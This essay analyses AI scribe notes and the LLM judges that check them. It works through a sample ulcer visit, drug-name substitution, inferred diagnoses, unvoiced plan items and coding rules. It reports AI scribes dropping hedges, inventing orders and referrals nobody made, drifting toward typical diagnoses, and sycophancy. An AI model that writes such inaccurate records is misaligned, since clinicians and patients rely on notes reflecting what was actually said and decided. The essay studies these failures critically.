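The ibuprofen answer is the most debatable. Someone who takes a drug with food "sometimes, but not always" may well take it without food often, or may skip food only once a week. "Not always with food" would allow for both. The introduction to *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes a patient with much the same symptoms who has taken ibuprofen daily for six months "without food", which drops the qualification entirely.

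Replacing "ulcers" with "peptic ulcer disease" in the claim about the father is reasonable, since the patient was talking about stomach problems and peptic ulcers are ulcers of the stomach or the first part of the bowel. The real fault is that the note sounds more certain than the patient did. In the printed transcript, the patient's sentence breaks off after "ulcers I", and the missing word is probably "think". A faithful version would be "Father had stomach problems, possibly ulcers".

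The penicillin entry is true, but it omits details a prescriber needs to judge the risk. Doctors treat a rash from years ago very differently from a reaction that closed the patient's throat, and many people with an old, mild reaction tolerate the drug when a specialist tests them.

The first five changes all make the history fit an ulcer slightly better. *Beyond Literal Summarization* then cites the family history among its reasons for accepting a diagnosis that the doctor never named, so omitting "I think" in one part of the note helps to support a claim in another. One note isn't enough to show that the model does this regularly, but one would expect it from a system that tends to complete familiar clinical patterns.

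Larger studies suggest that language models often drop hedges. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used a program to find 9,184 medical concepts in 1,200 hospital documents, each with a phrase showing how certain the writer was, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". They asked three models to summarise each document for another clinician or rewrite it for the patient. When the models included a concept, they kept its original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases and stated it as definite in 38% to 45%. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty helped, but even the best result kept the original level in only 63% of cases.

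The models seem better at recognising hedges than at preserving them. When Du and colleagues had one of the models rate how certain a single phrase sounded on a five-level scale, it chose the right level 78% of the time.

These figures probably don't apply directly to AI scribes, because the sources were written documents, not conversations, and the models are no longer among the strongest. About a third of the phrases were plain negatives such as "no evidence of", so the results aren't only about hedges. The scoring was automatic and may have counted some reworded hedges as lost.

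*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics before and after clinicians edited real AI scribe drafts. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges to 4,803 sections that had contained none and removed them from 3,135. When they replaced one hedge with another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly". Clinicians evidently care about how much doubt a note expresses, as well as whether it expresses any.

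The study had no transcripts, so it can't show whether clinicians were restoring doubts that someone had voiced or adding their own. Some hedges also serve other purposes. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Their list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt.

An audit can easily miss a lost hedge, where a note records a plan or possibility as done or definite. Fox and colleagues searched scribe notes for such cases and submitted 552 suspected ones to their panel of models. The panel confirmed 25 (4.5%), the lowest share of any category. It had to reject any suspected case it could defensibly refute, and how firmly a statement should have been worded is usually much more open to argument than whether a dose is wrong.

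### Why Zestril can become lisinopril

Drug names seem easier, because reference works list which names belong together. One such vocabulary is RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine publishes for drugs on the US market. It gives each drug concept an identifier and links concepts at several levels of detail:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Ingredient | lisinopril |
| Brand name | Zestril |
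| Ingredient and strength | lisinopril 10 mg |
| Ingredient, strength and form | lisinopril 10 mg oral tablet |
| The same, with the brand | lisinopril 10 mg oral tablet [Zestril] |

A program that looks up Zestril can follow the link to its ingredient and find only lisinopril, so replacing the brand name with the generic name doesn't change which drug the note lists. It omits the manufacturer, but that makes no practical difference for this drug. The generic name may even be more accurate, because many patients keep saying the brand name after the pharmacy has switched them to a generic.

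The man in the sample visit doesn't mention a strength, so the comparison can cover only the ingredient. A note with "lisinopril 10 mg" would add a fact, even though RxNorm lists that product.

Changing a generic name to a brand name is slightly different because it adds a manufacturer, as when a patient says "lisinopril" and the note has "Zestril". This is harmless for lisinopril but not for some other drugs.

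### Where brand and generic names stop being equivalent

*Beyond Literal Summarization* instructs its inference-allowing judge to treat brand and generic names as equivalent "under all circumstances", in either direction. This works for the paper's examples, Zestril (lisinopril) and Glucophage (metformin), but it is too broad as a general rule.

Combination products are the simplest counterexample. Zestoretic contains lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. If the patient takes Zestoretic but the note says "lisinopril", the diuretic is missing from the record, and a doctor who later finds low sodium in a blood test may not suspect one. A careful judge could reject "lisinopril" alone because the generic name of Zestoretic includes both ingredients. But the instruction doesn't require the judge to compare complete lists of ingredients, so a judge may accept the note after finding one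 match.

A modified-release drug has the same ingredient as the ordinary version, but the body absorbs it at a different speed. MS Contin is a slow-release form of morphine that patients usually take every 12 hours, whereas ordinary morphine tablets act for about four hours. If a note lists only "morphine 30 mg", the next prescriber can't tell which one the patient takes, and confusing them could leave the patient in pain or cause an overdose. RxNorm distinguishes the two because it treats extended release as part of the dose form, but a program that compares only ingredients will miss the difference.

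The same brand name can also mean different drugs in different countries. In the US, Flomax is tamsulosin, which eases the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. In Italy, companies have sold morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory drug, under the same name. A scribe that relies on a US vocabulary could record that an Italian visitor takes tamsulosin when he actually takes morniflumate. Even a lookup that works correctly would return the wrong drug, so the software needs to account for where the patient got the medicine.

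Finally, regulators advise doctors to prescribe some drugs by brand because small differences between products can matter. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives this advice for oral tacrolimus, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Unplanned switches between products have led to reports of toxicity and rejection. The MHRA also advises keeping patients on one manufacturer's version of certain epilepsy drugs, including phenytoin and carbamazepine. The US regulator, by contrast, rates most generic tacrolimus capsules as substitutes for the brand. But if a British transplant patient says "Advagraf", a once-daily form of tacrolimus, a note with only "tacrolimus" omits the brand and formulation, which the prescriber needs.

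A safer rule would accept a change of name only if both names refer to drugs with exactly the same ingredients and release form, and the brand has no clinical importance in that country. Alternatively, the scribe could write both names, as in "lisinopril (Zestril)". This makes the medication list longer, but it preserves what the patient said and lets the clinician check the change.

### Names that only sound alike

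Fox and colleagues found a note in which a scribe had recorded Cetraben as cetirizine. Cetraben is an emollient, a moisturiser for dry or eczema-prone skin. Cetirizine is an antihistamine taken by mouth for hay fever and hives. The names start with the same three letters, but the products have no active ingredient in common. The scribe therefore substituted one drug for another, and no synonym rule should treat the two names as equivalent.

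The error is easy to miss because both products are plausible for a patient with itchy skin. An LLM judge that checks whether the entry makes clinical sense may accept it. One that looks up the ingredients should reject it, if its vocabulary covers British products. If the lookup finds nothing, the judge should flag the name for a person to check instead of guessing a match. Some pairs are riskier to confuse, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. Both are on lists of commonly confused drug names.

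A lookup can't catch the error if the scribe's own transcript already has "cetirizine". Fox and colleagues could catch it because they checked the notes against transcripts that came with their collection of consultations, not the scribe's own. They did not search specifically for errors in drug terminology, so we can't tell from their study how common such substitutions are.

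## When may a note name a diagnosis the clinician did not state?

Naming a disease the doctor did not state adds a new claim to the note, unlike replacing "Zestril" with "lisinopril", which only changes the drug's name. In the sample visit, the doctor never gives a cause for the man's pain, yet the note's Assessment opens with "Peptic ulcer disease". *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts this as a valid clinical inference, but whether it is valid depends on what a reader takes the label to mean.

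### Why a scribe might supply the diagnosis

A working diagnosis is the explanation a clinician acts on until the evidence changes, and an Assessment without one can be nearly useless to the next reader. Suppose the man's breath test comes back positive while his doctor is on holiday. If the Assessment contains only "epigastric pain", the covering doctor can see that someone stopped the ibuprofen and started a proton pump inhibitor, but has to work out why. Vachhani and colleagues describe recording working diagnoses as standard and necessary, even when the clinician never says them aloud.

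Doctors also have ordinary reasons for leaving a diagnosis unsaid. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, interviewed doctors who had used a scribe in an Australian hospital's outpatient clinics. One still had to add to the notes because "I don't necessarily say everything". A consultant described giving patients only a general outline of their scan results, although the patients' GPs would want more precise terms. A doctor may therefore have a clear diagnosis in mind that is missing from the transcript. Abridge concedes that the correct note may depend on judgements that nobody said aloud.

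The doctor's actions can fill part of this gap. In the sample visit, the doctor explains that *H. pylori* can cause ulcers, orders a test for it and checks for anaemia, which a bleeding ulcer can cause. The doctor also stops a drug that can cause ulcers and starts one that helps them heal. These actions strongly suggest that the doctor was considering an ulcer.

A doctor's orders are stronger evidence of a diagnosis when they would make little sense without it. If a doctor prescribes an antiviral drug for a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest, the doctor almost certainly thinks it is shingles, because there is little other reason for the prescription. The orders in the sample visit are less specific, because they fit the usual approach to dyspepsia (pain or discomfort in the upper abdomen). According to *Low Prevalence of Clinically Significant Endoscopic Findings in Outpatients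 with Dyspepsia* (Abdeljawad, Wehbeh and Qayed, 2017), doctors can manage lower-risk patients either by testing for *H. pylori* and treating it or by trying a proton pump inhibitor. A doctor who thought an ulcer unlikely could therefore have ordered much the same things.

### Whose conclusion is it?

The main objection is that an Assessment reports the judgement of the clinician who signs it, whereas the inference-allowing judge checks the note against what a trained clinician would conclude. The treating doctor may have noticed something that nobody mentioned, or may want the test results before naming a disease. Even if nine out of ten doctors would write "peptic ulcer disease", the label misreports the judgement of a treating doctor who would not.

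In the Australian trial, Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service gave 100 clinicians an AI scribe for 16 weeks in 2024, and they used it in 7,499 consultations. One doctor wrote in the staff survey that it had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The doctor objected to the source of the conclusions, which may or may not have been medically reasonable. Memon and colleagues report that the scribe sometimes got the relevance or meaning of a discussion wrong and tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features.

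The trial can't show how often this happens. Only 43 clinicians answered the survey, and the 47% who reported hallucinations include those who saw invented allergies, blood pressures or living arrangements. The paper doesn't include the note behind the complaint or count the diagnoses that the scribe supplied. Before the trial, a senior clinician on the project team gave 18 of the scribe's notes an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination.

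The reported drift towards "typical features" makes an inferred diagnosis harder to check, because the model may alter the evidence as well as the conclusion. US researchers Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned in *JAMA* in January 2024 that errors in machine-written summaries could affect clinicians' decisions, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). EHRIntelligence reports that Goodman wanted standards that test summaries for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users what they seem to want.

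One extra symptom can be an error of this kind. If the sample note had listed black stools, the man would have appeared to have a bleeding ulcer. The note drops the patient's qualifications, which has a similar but milder effect. A doctor who checks the diagnosis against the Subjective section will find more support for it than the patient gave.

### Three claims under one label

People use "peptic ulcer disease" in an Assessment to make at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

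| Claim | What would support it | Support in the sample visit |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence fits peptic ulcer disease | Facts from the visit, combined with medical knowledge | Good: burning pain, daily ibuprofen, a father who may have had ulcers |
| This clinician suspects it | The clinician's own words, or orders that make little sense otherwise | Moderate: the doctor mentions ulcers when explaining a test |
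| The patient has it | Usually a direct look at the stomach and upper bowel | None: nobody has looked |

The evidence may fit a diagnosis, the doctor may suspect it, and the patient may have it, but any of these can be true without the others. The evidence may fit an ulcer although the doctor has ruled one out, perhaps after seeing a recent normal examination in the chart. A doctor may suspect an ulcer that turns out not to exist. A patient may also have an ulcer that causes no symptoms and that nobody suspects. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) similarly distinguishes between what a clinician observed, inferred and verified.

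*Beyond Literal Summarization* merges the claims when it defends the diagnosis by citing the ibuprofen, the symptoms, the family history and the order for an *H. pylori* test. The first three fit the diagnosis, and the test order also reveals something about the doctor's thinking, but none of this shows that the man has an ulcer.

The paper's wording of the diagnosis also varies. It is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) in the model example of a valid inference, "Peptic Ulcer Disease (NSAID induced)" in the list of verdicts, and "Peptic ulcer disease", with no hedge, in the printed note. The second version attributes the disease to NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen) while the doctor is still testing for *H. pylori*, the other main cause.

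The note lists the ulcer without a hedge, but the next entry in the Assessment is "rule out H. pylori co-infection". Because only the infection is marked as uncertain, a reader would naturally take the ulcer as settled. Doctors often write a suspected disease without a hedge and expect colleagues to understand, but that practice is a weak defence of the unhedged label in this note.

### How probable is an ulcer?

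Doctors diagnose some conditions, such as migraine, mainly from what the patient tells them. But an ulcer is a physical break in the lining, and doctors usually find one by endoscopy, passing a thin camera down the throat. Endoscopy studies therefore give a rough idea of how often patients like this man have an ulcer.

*What is the Prevalence of Clinically Significant Endoscopic Findings* (Nasseri-Moghaddam, Mousavian and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of adults from settings such as the general community and family doctors' clinics. Among those with dyspepsia, 4.4% had a peptic ulcer (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.7%) and 11.0% had erosive oesophagitis (damage to the lining of the gullet). More than 85% of the endoscopies were completely normal. Ulcers were the only finding more common in people with dyspepsia than in people without it (odds ratio 1.61). An ulcer is therefore unlikely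 when upper abdominal pain is the only evidence for it.

The man also takes ibuprofen almost every day, which raises the probability. Huang, Sridhar and Hunt (2002) pooled earlier studies of NSAIDs and *H. pylori*. In five controlled studies, 35.8% of people taking NSAIDs had ulcers, compared with 8.3% of controls, according to *NSAIDs & ulcers*, a summary in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet.

To combine this with the 4.4%, it helps to convert percentages to odds. The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so the two groups compare as follows:

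(0.358 / 0.642) ÷ (0.083 / 0.917) ≈ 6.2

Taking an NSAID multiplies the odds of an ulcer by about 6.2 in these studies. For a patient with dyspepsia, the calculation is then:

- starting odds: 0.044 / 0.956 ≈ 0.046
- odds with an NSAID: 0.046 × 6.2 ≈ 0.29
- probability: 0.29 / 1.29 ≈ 22%

Huang and colleagues also report that NSAIDs increased the risk of an ulcer by a smaller factor, 3.55, when *H. pylori* was already present. The table treats this factor as another multiplier of the odds and repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

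| Starting probability | Odds × 3.55 | Odds × 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8% | 14% |
| 4.4% | 14% | 22% |
| 6.7% | 20% | 31% |

These figures are crude, and several are probably too high. The 4.4% already includes some people who take NSAIDs, so the calculation partly counts the drug's effect twice. NSAIDs also cause stomach pain without ulcers, so taking one is weaker evidence of an ulcer among people who already have pain. Abdeljawad and colleagues reviewed 650 outpatients with dyspepsia at a hospital in Atlanta, 77.5% of whom took NSAIDs. Only 4.0% had an ulcer, with a rate of 5.4% among patients with at least one alarm feature, such as weight loss, and 1.3% among the rest. But 70% were on a proton pump inhibitor, and many waited weeks for their endoscopy, so some ulcers may have healed first.

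Trials with repeated endoscopies find many more ulcers. van de Laar, Schöfl and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive value of gastrointestinal symptoms and patient risk factors*, analysed 426 patients who took 500 mg of naproxen, another NSAID, twice a day. Within six months, 27.9% had developed an ulcer at least 3 mm across. That dose is considerably stronger than 400 mg of ibuprofen a day, and scheduled endoscopies also catch ulcers that would never have led anyone to see a doctor. *Drug-Associated Gastropathy*, a review, reports ulcers in 15% to 30% of people taking NSAIDs, but ulcers with symptoms in only 3% to 4.5%.

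In the naproxen trials, symptoms hardly distinguished patients with an ulcer from those without one. At the final visit, 35.0% of patients with an ulcer reported no pain, as did 32.8% of those without one. The man's burning pain after meals and at night is therefore probably weak evidence, even though it sounds like an ulcer. Starting from a 22% probability of an ulcer, the remaining evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 3.5 to make an ulcer as likely as not, and by about 32 to make it 90% likely. His father's possible ulcers and his evening wine are unlikely to raise the odds that much.

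The probability also depends on where the patient lives. *Peptic ulcer disease among dyspeptic patients at endoscopy unit* found ulcers in 35% of patients with dyspepsia in Gondar, Ethiopia, and in 47 of the 86 (55%) who took NSAIDs or aspirin. *Functional Dyspepsia, Peptic Ulcer, and Helicobacter pylori Infection in a Rural Community* reported ulcers in 28.6% of dyspeptic people in a part of South Asia where 78% of those tested carried *H. pylori*, although many of the ulcers had already healed. *Endoscopic Findings in Patients Presenting Dyspepsia* (AkbariRad, Firoozi and colleagues, 2025) found ulcers in 7.2% of patients at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran. An ulcer could therefore be more likely than not in Gondar and improbable in Atlanta given the same transcript, and an LLM judge may not have information about where the visit took place.

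For a patient in a country like the US, a fair estimate of the chance of an ulcer is between 5% and 30%. That is high enough for the note to say "suspected" or "possible". Doctors often act on possibilities they consider unlikely because missing them could cause serious harm, and a 15% chance of an ulcer is a good reason to stop ibuprofen. But the estimate is far too low for the note to say the patient "has" an ulcer. The transcript doesn't entail the disease even under the looser definition of entailment, which requires a conclusion to be most probably true.

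"Likely" is also wrong, since most readers would take it to mean a better than even chance. The only evidence in the paper's "Likely PUD" example is burning epigastric pain and antacid use, with no NSAID use, so the chance of PUD is closer to 4.4%, or about one patient in 23. The word would also attribute an estimate to a doctor who never gave one.

The note's other inferred diagnosis, gastroesophageal reflux disease, is easier to defend. Doctors often diagnose reflux from symptoms without an endoscopy, so naming the diagnosis alone requires less evidence. It still requires some sign that this doctor had reached that conclusion, and the transcript contains little evidence of that.

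### Coding an uncertain diagnosis

In the US, clinics and hospitals translate diagnoses into ICD-10-CM codes for billing and statistics. Under the current rules, CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), coders must not code an outpatient diagnosis that the clinician qualified with a term such as "probable", "suspected", "rule out" or "working diagnosis". They code what the clinician knows for certain, which may be only a symptom. For a hospital inpatient, the same rules have coders code a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established.

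| Wording of the diagnosis | Coded for an outpatient as | Coded for an inpatient at discharge as |
|---|---|---|
| "Epigastric pain" | Epigastric pain | Epigastric pain |
| "Epigastric pain, suspected peptic ulcer" | Epigastric pain | Peptic ulcer |
| "Peptic ulcer disease" | Peptic ulcer | Peptic ulcer |

Because the sample visit is an outpatient visit, the missing hedge changes the code from a symptom to a disease. A coder is unlikely to notice, because under the guidelines a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, and coders don't assess whether the patient meets the clinical criteria. They are supposed to query the provider if the documentation conflicts, but nothing in the sample note contradicts the ulcer diagnosis. The rule is based on the presumption that someone legally accountable for the diagnosis made the statement, and a scribe's inference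 meets that condition once the clinician signs the note.

The rationale for the inpatient rule is similar to the argument in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. The CDC explains that the tests and initial treatment for a suspected disease closely resemble those for an established one. But the rule applies only when the provider has documented the suspicion, and the guidelines exclude outpatients. Even for inpatients, coders may record some diagnoses, such as HIV, only when a provider has confirmed them.

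The choice of hedge also matters, because coders treat a "borderline" diagnosis as confirmed unless the classification has a separate entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes. A scribe that calls its inferred diagnoses "borderline" could therefore produce the same codes as one that states them without a hedge.

An inferred diagnosis can lead to a second one. Under the classification's rules, coders record certain pairs of conditions, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease, as causally related unless the documentation clearly states otherwise. If a scribe infers diabetes from metformin in a patient with chronic kidney disease, the coded record may show kidney disease caused by diabetes, although no clinician stated either the diabetes or the link.

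These rules give an outpatient clinician no reason to name a disease early. The guidelines describe symptom codes as "acceptable, even necessary" and note that a diagnosis may take two or more visits to confirm. Under the guidelines, clinicians should code each visit to the level of certainty known at the time, which for this man means coding epigastric pain.

### How the label outlives the visit

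Clinicians also keep a problem list, a running summary of a patient's conditions that later readers often check before opening any individual note. If someone copies "peptic ulcer disease" onto the list, it is separated from the symptoms and orders that would show how tentative the diagnosis was. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient whose AI-written note contained errors that other clinicians then copied into their own notes. The errors created obstacles for the patient, who was applying for short-term disability and medical leave. As the article points out, later clinicians may assume that someone has verified what they find in the chart.

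An unconfirmed ulcer diagnosis is particularly likely to stay in the record, because none of the tests in the sample visit can rule it out. The breath test detects an infection, and a normal blood count doesn't exclude an ulcer that isn't bleeding. The man will probably feel better after he stops ibuprofen and takes a proton pump inhibitor. A later reader may take that as confirmation, but the same treatment also relieves reflux and irritation in people who don't have an ulcer. If he recovers, his clinicians will have little reason to do the endoscopy that could correct the diagnosis.

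The label could then affect his care for years. Abdeljawad and colleagues include a previously documented ulcer among the alarm features that favour endoscopy, so his next episode of stomach pain might lead to a procedure he doesn't need. In the naproxen trials, 51.4% of patients with a history of ulcers developed a new one, compared with 25.7% of those without. A doctor who knows about this risk may refuse him anti-inflammatory drugs for his knee because of an ulcer that nobody saw.

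A premature diagnosis can also discourage doctors from looking for another cause. Five of the 650 patients in Atlanta had cancer, and all five had at least one alarm feature. The man may have lost a couple of pounds, which is weak evidence of anything, especially since he has been eating less. But a doctor who believes an ulcer explains the pain may not ask about his weight again.

Hedging the diagnosis avoids most of this and keeps the Assessment useful. "Epigastric pain with daily ibuprofen use; possible peptic ulcer, *H. pylori* test ordered" gives the covering doctor the likely reasoning, and an outpatient coder would record only the pain. The wording still attributes a suspicion to the treating doctor, but the doctor's remark about ulcers supports it. A doctor who is more certain can quickly delete "possible", but if the note left out the hedge, a less certain doctor would have to notice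 that it was missing from a sentence that already reads well.

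## When may a note record a plan or an examination nobody voiced?

An inferred diagnosis can be right about the patient even if the doctor never thought of it, but a Plan entry is true only if someone decided, ordered or advised what it records. If nobody ordered a blood test, "order blood test" is a false record, however useful the test would be. Similarly, an examination finding reports that somebody looked, listened, felt or measured.

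The sample note's Plan includes four items the doctor never mentioned: blood-pressure monitoring, reassessment in four to eight weeks, a non-penicillin regimen if the *H. pylori* test is positive, and referral with upper endoscopy if symptoms persist. Its Objective section opens with "Alert, in no acute distress", which nobody said either.

### What a guideline can support

A clinical guideline recommends steps for a type of patient, so it can show that a step is advisable, but not that this doctor chose it, ordered it or explained it to the patient. Any of these can happen without the others. A doctor may decide on a test and forget to order it, or order it on screen and never mention it.

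An unspoken order therefore isn't always an invented one. If the doctor ordered an HbA1c test in the clinic's ordering system without mentioning it aloud, the system's record would support the entry in the note, even with no evidence in the transcript. A scribe without access to that system can't distinguish this visit from one in which nobody ordered the test.

Mistakes of this kind will do more damage once software acts on what it hears. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes pulling orders out of conversations, straight into the electronic record, as a natural next step after automated notes. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) gives the task's definition of an order, which has four parts:

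order = (type, description, reason, provenance)

Each order has a type (medication, laboratory test, imaging or follow-up) and a provenance, which is the turns in the conversation that support it. In the overview's sample consultation, the doctor says they want an HbA1c in about a month to see whether anything needs adjusting. A guideline could have suggested the test, but the timing and the reason came from the doctor.

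A reviewer can apply the same check to the sample note. The transcript supports the breath test, because the doctor says "I'll order" it. Nobody in the transcript requests blood-pressure monitoring, a later reassessment, a particular kind of antibiotic treatment or a referral.

### Orders, suggestions and safety constraints

How much it matters that nobody voiced a Plan entry depends on what the entry records. An order implies that the clinician requested something, so it needs support from the clinician's words or an entry in the ordering system. The prompt in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies with MedGemma for Medical Order Extraction* (2025) restricts the model to orders that the doctor explicitly states and forbids it to infer others. A false order can lead to an unnecessary blood draw or leave a later clinician looking for a result that never existed.

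A conditional suggestion, such as "consider referral if symptoms persist", doesn't yet commit anyone to act. A guideline can support the advice, but in a Plan that the doctor signs, the sentence also implies that the doctor had this next step in mind.

A safety constraint, which limits what anyone may do later, is the easiest kind of unspoken entry to defend because it can follow from a stated fact without any decision by the doctor. For example, if a patient reports a penicillin allergy, the note can include a warning against prescribing penicillins.

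| Entry in the sample note | What the visit contains | What the entry claims | Supported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monitor blood pressure" | Hypertension in the chart; the patient takes Zestril | Someone will check it | None |
| "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" | Return in four weeks, or sooner if worse | A second, possibly later review | "Follow up in 4 weeks, sooner if worse" |
| Treat "using a non-penicillin regimen" | A rash from penicillin years ago | A limit on future treatment | "Reports past rash with penicillin; check before prescribing amoxicillin" |
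| "Consider gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy" | No mention of either | The doctor has a next step in mind | None |

Monitoring blood pressure is good advice for this man. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril, so his readings may change when he stops taking ibuprofen. But the entry omits who should measure his blood pressure and how often, and a later reader may assume that someone is already doing it.

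The reassessment entry is worse because it makes the doctor's actual instruction ambiguous. The note lists both the four-week follow-up and a second interval, so a receptionist could book the man for week eight and still be following the note.

The note's eight-week interval may come from standard treatment lengths. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS in England, recommends a proton pump inhibitor for four weeks for uninvestigated dyspepsia, four or eight weeks for reflux disease, and eight weeks for a diagnosed ulcer in someone taking NSAIDs. The doctor's four weeks fits the advice for uninvestigated dyspepsia. Eight weeks fits the ulcer or reflux disease that the note inferred, so a diagnosis nobody voiced may have led to an interval nobody voiced.

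*Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts the referral entry, noting that NICE advises doctors to consider referring people whose symptoms don't respond to treatment. That advice partly supports the entry, but NICE uses "consider" to mark a weaker recommendation than "offer", whereas in a Plan the word describes what this doctor intends. The likely harm is small, though a patient who reads his notes online might expect a referral his doctor never thought about, and a colleague might take the mention of endoscopy as the doctor's own judgment.

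The entry for the proton pump inhibitor is more careful. It leaves out the specific drug and dose, which the doctor doesn't state, although a model could easily have filled in omeprazole 20 mg, a common choice. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) offers a way to complete such an order without guessing. Its prompt tells a model to ask the clinician one clarifying question when an order is missing or vague. A medication order is adequate only if it includes the drug's name, its dose, and its frequency or route. The model must never invent an order that the transcript doesn't imply. In the sample visit, it could ask which proton pump inhibitor the doctor wants and at what dose.

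The note is less accurate about ibuprofen. The doctor stops it "for now", but the note records it as discontinued "immediately", which omits the hint that the man might restart it.

### A test that nobody mentioned

*Beyond Literal Summarization* defends an unspoken HbA1c order, which breaks the paper's own rule that the judge must flag any test nobody mentioned. The rule's wording allows for inference about diagnoses but not tests, since the judge must flag a diagnosis that is "neither stated nor inferable" from the symptoms, but a test simply if it is "not mentioned". Reading "not mentioned" as "not mentioned and not inferable" would remove the conflict, but the flag would then add almost nothing, because the judge's ordinary steps already reject claims that it can't reasonably infer.

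The sample note has the same conflict. Its Plan mentions upper endoscopy, which nobody brought up, so the rule requires a flag. The conflict doesn't appear in the published list of verdicts because the claim that was accepted there, "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", leaves out the endoscopy.

A better fix would treat orders and suggestions differently. "Order HbA1c" would count as unsupported unless someone ordered the test, while "consider HbA1c" could be allowed as advice if the note made clear that it didn't come from the doctor. Vachhani and colleagues worry that penalising inference will lead to clinically incomplete notes, and this fix would keep the useful suggestion.

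Leaving the entry out would also avoid hiding a gap in care. If the doctor forgot to order an HbA1c, an invented "order HbA1c" might lead them to notice the missing order and place it. But doctors review these drafts as records of what they have just done, often quickly, and could easily assume that the order had gone through. If the draft didn't mention HbA1c, they would at least not be falsely reassured.

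### Optum's rule, and what its checker skips

By contrast, the note-writing prompt by Fatehi and colleagues at Optum classifies plausible-sounding management that nobody discussed as "a fabrication, not a reasonable inference", and requires every Plan item to trace back to a specific statement in the dialogue. Its examples of forbidden boilerplate include a follow-up in some number of weeks, referral to a specialist if needed, and continued monitoring. Three of the four additions in the sample note closely match these examples.

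Under the revision prompt, the model must remove any Plan item that the checking stage rejects, unless a statement in the dialogue supports it. It must not reword the item to sound more plausible. This precaution is sensible because a reworded claim would still be unsupported and would be harder to spot.

A strict reading of the rule also removes the non-penicillin regimen, because nobody discussed antibiotics during the visit. Leaving it out does only modest harm as long as the allergy stays under Subjective, where a prescriber should look for it. But the patient did report the allergy, and a warning about it is more useful next to the treatment it affects than three sections earlier.

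The checks are looser than the writing rule, because the prompt that extracts Plan claims for checking skips generic phrases such as "monitor symptoms" and "educate the patient". The stated reason is that nobody can verify them against the dialogue, but some of them can be verified. For "educate the patient", a judge can look for a passage in which the doctor explains something to the patient, and reject the phrase if there isn't one.

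Another weakness is that the extraction prompt defines a verifiable Plan claim as a specific action explicitly discussed in the dialogue, but the extractor apparently receives only the note. When Fatehi and colleagues account for costs, they list the prompts that include the transcript, and the extraction prompt isn't among them. The extractor would then have to infer from the note what was discussed. If it infers that nobody discussed an item, it may drop that item before it reaches the judge.

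GPT-4.1 wrote one of the paper's sample notes for a patient who needed surgery to remove a small tumour from a vertebra. The last line of the note's Plan is "Patient education provided regarding procedure details and expectations." The note passed on the first attempt with a perfect factual score. The surgeon may well have explained the operation, but the score is poor evidence of that, because the extractor's instructions probably excluded the line. The line also deserves more scrutiny than "monitor symptoms" because it reports that a conversation took place, and someone could later cite it to argue that the patient understood what the surgery involved.

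A separate check, which scores how well the sections of a note fit together, does catch some generic plans. Fatehi and colleagues inspected ten notes that had narrowly failed it, and the faults included generic Plan content under an Assessment that named specific diagnoses. But the check compares the note's sections only with each other, so an invented endoscopy referral that fits an inferred ulcer could score better than a vague plan that invents nothing.

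### When the doctor departs from the guideline

The sample visit shows why guideline advice doesn't reliably show what a doctor did. The doctor orders a urea breath test and, moments later, starts a proton pump inhibitor, without telling the patient which should come first. In the test, the patient swallows urea, and *H. pylori* breaks it down with an enzyme, which changes the carbon dioxide in the breath. A proton pump inhibitor can suppress the enzyme's activity, so the test may miss an infection.

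NICE therefore recommends a two-week gap between the drug and the test. The *Vth Brazilian Consensus Conference on Helicobacter pylori Infection* also recommends 14 days, with 100% agreement among its experts. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for one brand of breath test, a negative result doesn't count if the patient took a proton pump inhibitor in the previous two weeks, and the test should be repeated two weeks after the patient stops the drug. A positive result can still indicate infection. In a quality standard, NICE tells patients that their GP will say whether to stop the drug before the test.

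A scribe that follows the guidelines might add "complete breath test before starting PPI" to the Plan. That would be good advice, but the record would be false because the doctor never gave it. Suppose the man takes his first tablet that evening, has the test a week later and gets a negative result. If the note shows only that the doctor ordered the test and started the drug on the same day, the next clinician has reason to repeat the test. The invented instruction would instead give the clinician reason to trust the result, and an infection may go untreated.

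The doctor may also have had a good reason to depart from the guideline. Malfertheiner and Schulz (2025), in *Ways to improve the negative impact of proton pump inhibitors*, accept the two-week rule but note that stopping the drug is often not feasible. This doctor may have thought that the pain needed treatment at once, or may have left the instructions to the nurse who arranges the test. Neither the transcript nor a guideline can show which is true.

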